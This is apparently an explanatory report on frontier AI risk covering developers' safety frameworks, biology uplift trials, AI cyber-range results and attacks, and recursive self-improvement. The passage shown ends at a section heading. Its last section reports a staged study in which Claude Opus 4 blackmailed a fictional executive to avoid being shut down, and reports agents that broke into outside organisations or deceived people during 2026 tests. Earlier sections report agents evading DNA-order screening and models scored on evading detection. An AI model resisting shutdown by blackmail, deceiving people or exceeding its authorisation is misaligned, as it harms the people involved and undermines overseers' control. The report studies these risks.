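Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and works backwards to what a model would have to contribute. Meta would stop development if a model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta could not reduce the risk. If a model would significantly help but not make the outcome possible, Meta would not release it. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model might not meet the threshold for stopping development if a rival's model already offered the same help.

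Musk's xAI set numerical thresholds in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it appears to believe. Outsiders can check these numbers more easily than a "strong argument". But a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and honesty in a test is at best an indirect measure of whether people could lose control of a system.

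The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk in areas including cyberattacks, biological threats, manipulation and loss of control. Under the framework, developers should add controls if a model crosses a yellow line and suspend development or deployment if it crosses a red line.

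| Framework | Risks covered | Trigger | Required response | Who decides | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Any of four thresholds | Anthropic's own planned measures; delay only in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model, or if the trust asks |
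| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High or Critical level | Safeguards at High, varying by area; halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate ones | Chief executive or his appointee; the board can reverse the decision | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Alert threshold, then Critical Capability Level | Closer study after an alert; safety case before release at a critical level | Internal governance body | Outside experts where the company thinks it appropriate |
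| Meta (2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards a catastrophe, or uniquely enabling one | No release for significant help; halt if the model uniquely enables it | Senior leaders | Outside experts advise on threats |
| xAI (2025) | Malicious use; loss of control | Failure to meet numerical test limits | Improve safeguards until the model meets the limits for deployment | The company | None required |
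| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | Cyberattacks; biological threats; manipulation; loss of control | Yellow or red line | More controls at yellow; suspension at red | The developer | Recommends outside oversight |

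## Can frontier models help people cause mass harm?

Nearly all of these frameworks set a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, and most set one for cyberattacks. In choosing these thresholds, developers assumed that a shortage of expertise now protects the public and that a capable model could end that shortage. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and hands-on experience, and must overcome defences that AI may strengthen too.

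In biology, researchers have measured how much models help people, and the best trial found little benefit from models that are now more than a year old. In cybersecurity, researchers have mostly measured what models can do without human help, and have found that they can do a great deal.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. The researchers gave participants no instructions for the experiments and did not tell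 them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With only nine successes in all, chance matters a lot. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the model group instead of about five. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter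 or more than doubled it.

The result counts against the most alarming expectations for mid-2025 models. If those models had turned most novices into competent virologists, about 40 people would have finished. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, overestimating both how well novices would do on their own and how much the models would help.

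Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks of the trial in one statistical model and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. If the same gain applied at each of three independent stages, people with AI would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. But in the same model, the estimated gain for the core sequence was only about 1.3-fold, again with a wide interval.

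The models seem to have been most useful for getting started. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step. In cell culture, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The models were worse at helping people assemble DNA, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

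The trial left out obstacles that an attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Yet five beginners completed the core tasks without AI, so lack of training is a weaker barrier than many people assume.

People with some university training in biology may also be better to study than the average novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that they may gain more from the models because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the models' effect on participants' cell culture work, but none of the participants had much laboratory experience.

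### Newer models and work on a computer

Models look much stronger on tasks that require no hands-on work. The same review cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, finds that these models far surpass PhD-level experts on its biology questions, but adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives.

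Automation might eventually make manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments and evading the screening of DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In three laboratory checks, a robot running code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Assembling DNA is a small part of making a virus, and someone still has to obtain the robot and the materials. But the screening result weakens the case for relying on DNA companies to stop an attacker who has already had help from a chatbot.

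Human trials have not kept up with the models. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had ten or fewer participants or were short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI developer Reflection, which compared how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus when using an early version of its model Beam or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The participants did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant.

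Reflection measured only marginal risk, so even a large trial that found no difference between Beam and Kimi K3 would not show whether both help a novice a great deal. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 5.5 has reached its threshold for known weapons but not its threshold for new ones. This is compatible with the trial's result, because Opus 5.5 came out a year after the trial ended and the threshold for known weapons concerns people who may know more than the trial's participants. In Anthropic's judgement, a shortage of specialists still holds back well-funded teams that want a new weapon.

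### What models can do in a test network

AISI tests models' hacking ability in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which taking over a company network requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

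| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
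| Zero Energy | A company research network with stronger security | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had solved that range before. It also matters more for mass harm, since an attack on industrial equipment can injure people directly.

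AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By February its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran its own tests with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

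Two independent estimates make fast growth credible, but AISI's measure is close to its upper limit. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models in that analysis solved almost all of them even with a tight limit on computing. The test therefore can't measure how much longer a task those models could complete.

In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cybersecurity simulation with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its completed runs, which would happen only about 3% of the time if its true success rate were 75%, so this result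 is much firmer than the one from April. The median successful run cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

### How a test differs from a defended network

The biggest difference is that nobody was watching. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and cut the connection. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits:

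- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.
- One group of Windows security features was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Other considerations suggest the test was fair or even hard. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI expects that better software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable claim about the models'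 ability, but it doesn't follow that they would do at least as well against a network with staff on duty, and Haigh warns against reading the result that way.

Models have made less progress in evading detection. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on this skill, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

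### Recorded attacks

Criminals and states already use AI to break into networks. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself (Booz Allen, *The Offensive Frontier*, 2026). The best-documented recent case involves ARTEX, free software that connects an AI model of the user's choice to hacking tools. Its Chinese developer released it in summer 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing.

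On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, around the world since at least August. They had taken personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations by compromising customers of one backup service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*).

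The attackers mostly didn't use the most capable models. The FBI found that they favoured cheap Chinese models that were easy to misuse, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic can't prevent attacks that use other developers' models. They may delay criminals' access to stronger abilities, but that delay is getting shorter. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests, and AISI has since measured a narrower gap. If the gap were still six months, a model that anyone could download would match GPT-6 Astra by about March 2027.

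British officials report a similar rise. The NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the increase may be because victims have learned to recognise and report such attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC says the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lack. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

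The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, took its online services down after an attack in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack AI-enabled. But Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham did not describe what AI had done, and that other government statements inferred its use from the attack's speed. The attack disrupted a system that millions depend on, but payments continued and there were no known deaths.

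All these cases fall far short of OpenAI's cut-off for severe harm. One reason may be that most criminals want money. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. An attacker can still kill people without meaning to, for example by locking a hospital's computers.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

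Defenders can use the same models. A company could pay $168 to have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of its network, then fix whatever the model found. As with fuzzers, the company could give the model full access to the company's code, and fixing a flaw would block every attacker who relies on it. But the company would need a version of the model that does not refuse the task, and staff with time to make the repairs. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

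ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual figures began through four well-known routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Finding flaws was therefore not the difficulty for most victims. Known defences would stop many of these attacks, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in resilience. But organisations have neglected those defences for years, and AI now lets attackers search for the neglected systems with little effort. The NCSC wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

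Speed also helps the attacker by leaving defenders less time to respond to alerts. ARTEX's heavy network activity may trigger alerts, but a team that reads the night's alerts at nine in the morning is too late to stop an intruder who got in at two and had control by five. Automatic responses could remove this delay, but they would sometimes shut out legitimate users. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the FBI has begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against such fast intrusions.

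The available figures are counts of attacks and do not show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026, but that period ended just before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### What would settle each half

Research on biological risk clearly needs a larger trial with current models. At the completion rates Hong and colleagues saw, a standard calculation suggests that a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing. A longer trial could use fewer people if more of them finished. The trial should include people with biology degrees and have participants choose and obtain harmless stand-ins for the materials, since many sceptics expect attackers to fail at that stage. If the group with AI finished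 several times as often as the group without it, it would be hard to maintain that the need for materials and manual skill is enough protection. If the AI group did no better, and enough people finished in both groups, there would be less reason to worry about novices using that generation of models.

Such an answer would soon be out of date. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then developers had released stronger models. A laboratory could at least show the direction of change by repeating the same trial with each new generation of models.

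For cybersecurity, AISI plans a better-isolated version of Zero Energy, in which models will start outside the network in some tests and inside it in others. A more informative experiment would measure how often the model reaches its goal before a security team stops it, first when the team has no AI tools and then when it does. Researchers should also run a trial like those already done in biology, giving a model to some human attackers and not to others, because AISI did not measure how much the models help a person.

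Even good experiments can't show whether hospitals and power companies will install security fixes in time. Governments could find out by requiring these organisations to report how long they leave known flaws unfixed, how quickly they detect intruders and what each successful attack costs. If losses kept rising at organisations that had repaired their systems promptly, attackers would be gaining an advantage that ordinary security can't remove. The main problem would be neglect if the losses were concentrated among organisations that had been slow to make repairs or hadn't made them.

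## Will AI research automate itself and run ahead of control?

Researchers who study misuse already struggle to finish a trial before stronger models come out. They would fall further behind if AI systems took over the research that produces those models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control. A flaw that people missed in one model could carry over into the successor that model built.

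People use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways (METR, 2026). Some mean any process in which better models help improve AI further, some mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some mean research that runs without people. The weakest kind already happens whenever an engineer at an AI company has a model fix some code. The most important question for control is whether the feedback can keep speeding up progress without more people or chips.

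### When progress speeds itself up

If a laboratory automated all its research and had a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of its software would let it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But they would have used up the easier ideas, so the next doubling would take more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the return to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

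With a return of two, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last. Twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes only about 0.7 times as long. With a return of one half, each doubling takes four times as much research and therefore twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

| Doubling of efficiency | Return of 2 | Return of 1 | Return of ½ |
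|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |

Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if the return is greater than one. Taken literally, a return of two would produce infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years. The acceleration would have to stop before then, and much of the dispute is about how soon it would.

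Computing power for experiments is one likely limit on how fast automated AI research can go. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 test runs a month. Ten times as many AI researchers might propose ten times as many ideas, but they could still test only 100. They might choose better ideas to test, but that would probably help much less than running ten times as many tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest.

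AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. If two processes each use half of a training run's computing and AI nearly eliminates the computing that one of them needs, the run becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can improve the other part. Many past improvements also helped large training runs more than small ones, so new methods might bring little benefit if the supply of chips stopped growing.

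### An estimate of the loop's strength

Real laboratories have automated only part of their research, so a better model does not raise research effort in proportion to its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, two of whom work at METR, estimated how strong the feedback is in practice using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

If software efficiency and research inputs have each been tripling every year, the return to research is about one. Judging by past models, software must become roughly 15% more efficient to gain one point on the index. The loop of AI improving AI research therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes that research at least 15% more productive. If a point adds less than that, each round of improvement contributes less to the next.

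Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain. Over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

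This is the most careful calculation available, but it is not robust. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, so a 9% gain is enough. The average since early 2025 could also understate the current gain per point, which they believe has been increasing. The two METR authors say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

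Even a self-sustaining loop might start slowly, because each improvement takes time to produce better research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accounts for this delay. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would lengthen the delay without changing the return to research.

### Whether models are improving faster

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing and companies could no longer expand it so quickly.

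METR's tasks, like AISI's hacking tests, may now be too short to test that prediction. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, and Anthropic notes that this was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Tenfold growth from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about a month of full-time work within a year. Confirming that would require tasks that take people a month, which are expensive to build and calibrate.

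The Epoch index has no such ceiling yet, and its scores for public models show little acceleration. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, gives GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) a score of 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. In September, the writer Ramez Naam asked in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* why the predicted speed-up was missing, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

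Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence Naam could not have seen, benchmark scores for unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. So Naam may have been right about the public record while Anthropic was speeding up internally.

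The interval understates the uncertainty because it leaves out doubt about how METR analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

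METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. METR is confident that the computing power used for training did not start growing faster. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in the next year. That finding matters most for the feedback argument, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

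These results superseded Anthropic's August finding of a less than twofold acceleration, and the company has since said that it has met its threshold. However, a doubled rate of progress does not imply a self-sustaining loop, because progress would settle at the new speed if AI then stopped getting better at helping.

### How much of the research AI does

In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. A model might rate a task as led by Claude because Claude wrote most of the text, even if a person made the one decision that mattered. The figure also doesn't measure how valuable the tasks were. If Claude had completely taken over a typical 26% of the work, the same staff could do only about 1.35 times as much. Most of a doubling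 in speed would then have to come from help with work that people still lead.

Staff report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews in the autumn, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But people judge such gains badly. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

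Under Cunningham and colleagues' method, a 12-fold gain over 16 index points would put the loop almost exactly at the threshold. The internal model is almost certainly more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if the 12-fold gain is taken at face value, the average gain per point is slightly too small to reach the threshold. But the latest doubling came within a few months, and the gain per point over those months could have been higher.

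A 12-fold gain for an individual and a twofold gain for the company can both be real. If writing code takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, work that took 100 hours still takes 55. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic. Companies may remove this constraint by letting AI review the code, but that weakens one of the checks on which control depends.

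Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The chart does not measure how much research this spending produces. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, according to the blogger therandomarchivist in *2027*. That level is comparable to giving every researcher a capable engineering assistant, which is well short of research without people.

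Agents have done worse in tests of whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and both models are older than Astra.

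METR tested a narrower skill with a contest in which people train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Human contributors had made the training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to start from and up to $10,000 each to spend, but they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports.

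*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but running it for longer yields few of the higher apples. A new model is like a taller robot that can reach more of them, so each one might bring a burst of improvements and then a lull. As of November, METR still thought AI could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

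Evidence also suggests that models are getting better at choosing what to try, a skill sceptics often call research taste. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, ran the comparison itself, and choosing well between possible next steps is easier than deciding which problem is worth a year's work.

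### Doubts about the argument itself

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives reasons to expect self-improvement to slow down. One is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, maintaining the historical growth in chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that growth often runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

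The chip example supports him less than it seems to. Over the four decades that economists studied, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That is a return of about five doublings of density for each doubling of researchers. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. His point about performance is harder to answer, since the loop fails if greater capability adds too little to research. Cunningham and colleagues find that this link is the most uncertain and that current models seem to fall short on it.

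Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of that world to plan. If he is right, automated research could improve language models only up to a point.

Yet AI research is largely writing code, running experiments and reading results, and a system could become very good at these without understanding the world as a person does. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It might transform mathematics and software while medicine and management changed slowly. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy but would be less reassuring about cyberattacks. A narrow system might also discover the new kind of learning that LeCun thinks is missing.

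Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, dismisses the idea that AI will start producing ever better AI by itself. In elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?*, he argues that a system would have to improve its training, obtain better hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world. Published experiments give him some support. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys systems that revise their own programs or training, and finds that some keep useful changes and a few get better at making further ones. None has shown reliably accelerating improvement. But these experiments use far less computing power than the leading companies have, and AI research at those companies could speed up while people are still involved in it.

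### Control can fall behind sooner

AI progress can outpace the people who check it even if AI does not speed up its own development. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and in the same months Anthropic finished training two more internal models. If a safety test takes six months and the pace of progress doubles, then by the time the results arrive, the newest models will be ahead of the tested one by what used to be a year's progress.

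AI can help close some of that gap by speeding up safety research. It probably helps most where a computer can check the answer, such as finding bugs in monitoring software. There is no such check for whether a model's good behaviour is sincere. AI could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, even if companies assigned the same number of AI researchers to each.

### Why the forecasts are two decades apart

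The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Their dates are far apart but compatible, because they are for different events. The table also includes OpenAI's target, a forecast by Anthropic's Jack Clark and a pilot survey that METR published in August 2025.

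| Forecast | What has to happen | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | A model can advance research on deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Clark | A system could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot survey | Effective computing, which counts both chips and better methods, grows three times as fast | By 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
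| FRI panel | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

An AI could replace every programmer at OpenAI in 2028 and still, for many years, be a worse negotiator or therapist than the best people. The FRI panel's definition requires success in every such occupation, so its date depends on the hardest one. *AI 2027* also builds its scenario around its estimate of the most likely year, while the FRI dates are medians.

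Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In *AI 2027*, a strong feedback loop leads from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. If that happened, AI would soon meet FRI's definition too. Someone who expects automated coding in 2028 and the broader milestone in 2050 must think that the loop is weak or that it speeds up only a narrow set of skills.

Recent errors in forecasting AI progress have mostly been underestimates. FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These errors are a good reason to move forecasts of automated coding and research earlier. They are weaker evidence about other occupations, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that someone can score.

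### What the next two years could show

A slowdown in the supply of chips would be especially informative. If power shortages or a fall in investment held computing power steady in 2027 or 2028 and models still improved faster each quarter, the acceleration would be coming from software, which would be strong evidence against the doubters' argument from bottlenecks. If progress slowed along with the chip supply, the doubters would have been largely right, however much code the models wrote.

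Companies could run a better test, without waiting for a shortage, by randomly giving some research teams the newest model and others its predecessor. Each team would have the same computing budget, and the companies would compare how much each improved a training method. A gain of more than 15% for each point on the Epoch index would suggest a self-sustaining loop, although better data are needed to set that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have asked laboratories to publish the main missing figures, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI.

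Other signs would be easier for outsiders to see. The fast view would gain support if public models from several companies showed the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic, or if agents produced study results that the original researchers accepted as better than their own. It would lose support if Anthropic's rate fell back towards its old trend while its staff relied on AI more than ever, or if the gains stayed within coding, mathematics and other work that a computer can check.

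## Do models act against their developers' wishes, and would tests show it?

An AI system that did most of a laboratory's research would often work unsupervised, so people would need to know what it does when a task goes badly and nobody is watching. During tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI in July 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations or tried to deceive people there.

People draw very different conclusions from these incidents, partly because they run together three claims that need different evidence:

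- Models sometimes take unauthorised actions. One well-documented case can establish this, if investigators have both the model's instructions and a record of what it did.
- Models do so because of lasting aims. Researchers would have to show that a model pursues the same end when its task, instructions and rewards change, ideally at some cost to the task.
- Such aims would survive training and testing. Researchers would have to train against the aim, see the model pass its tests, and then find it still pursuing the aim where it saw no sign of a test.

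MIRI's argument against superintelligence needs something close to all of these claims. The case for closer monitoring needs only the claim about unauthorised actions.

### Staged scenarios and their critics

Before 2026, most of the evidence came from situations that researchers had invented. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In one version, the researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

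*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, criticised research on AI "scheming" for relying too much on anecdotes, often lacking proper comparisons, and using words that assumed a motive. A model that blackmails a fictional executive might only be continuing a story whose ending the researchers had made obvious. The paper compared this research to studies of ape language in the 1970s, when some scientists took striking examples of signing as evidence of grammar. Later analysis suggested that one famous chimpanzee had largely been copying his trainers.

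Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2026 incidents. Nobody wrote a plot for the agents, the victims were real, and investigators could count how many agents took part. But investigators still have to infer a model's motive from what it does and from the reasoning it writes down.

### What happened at Hugging Face

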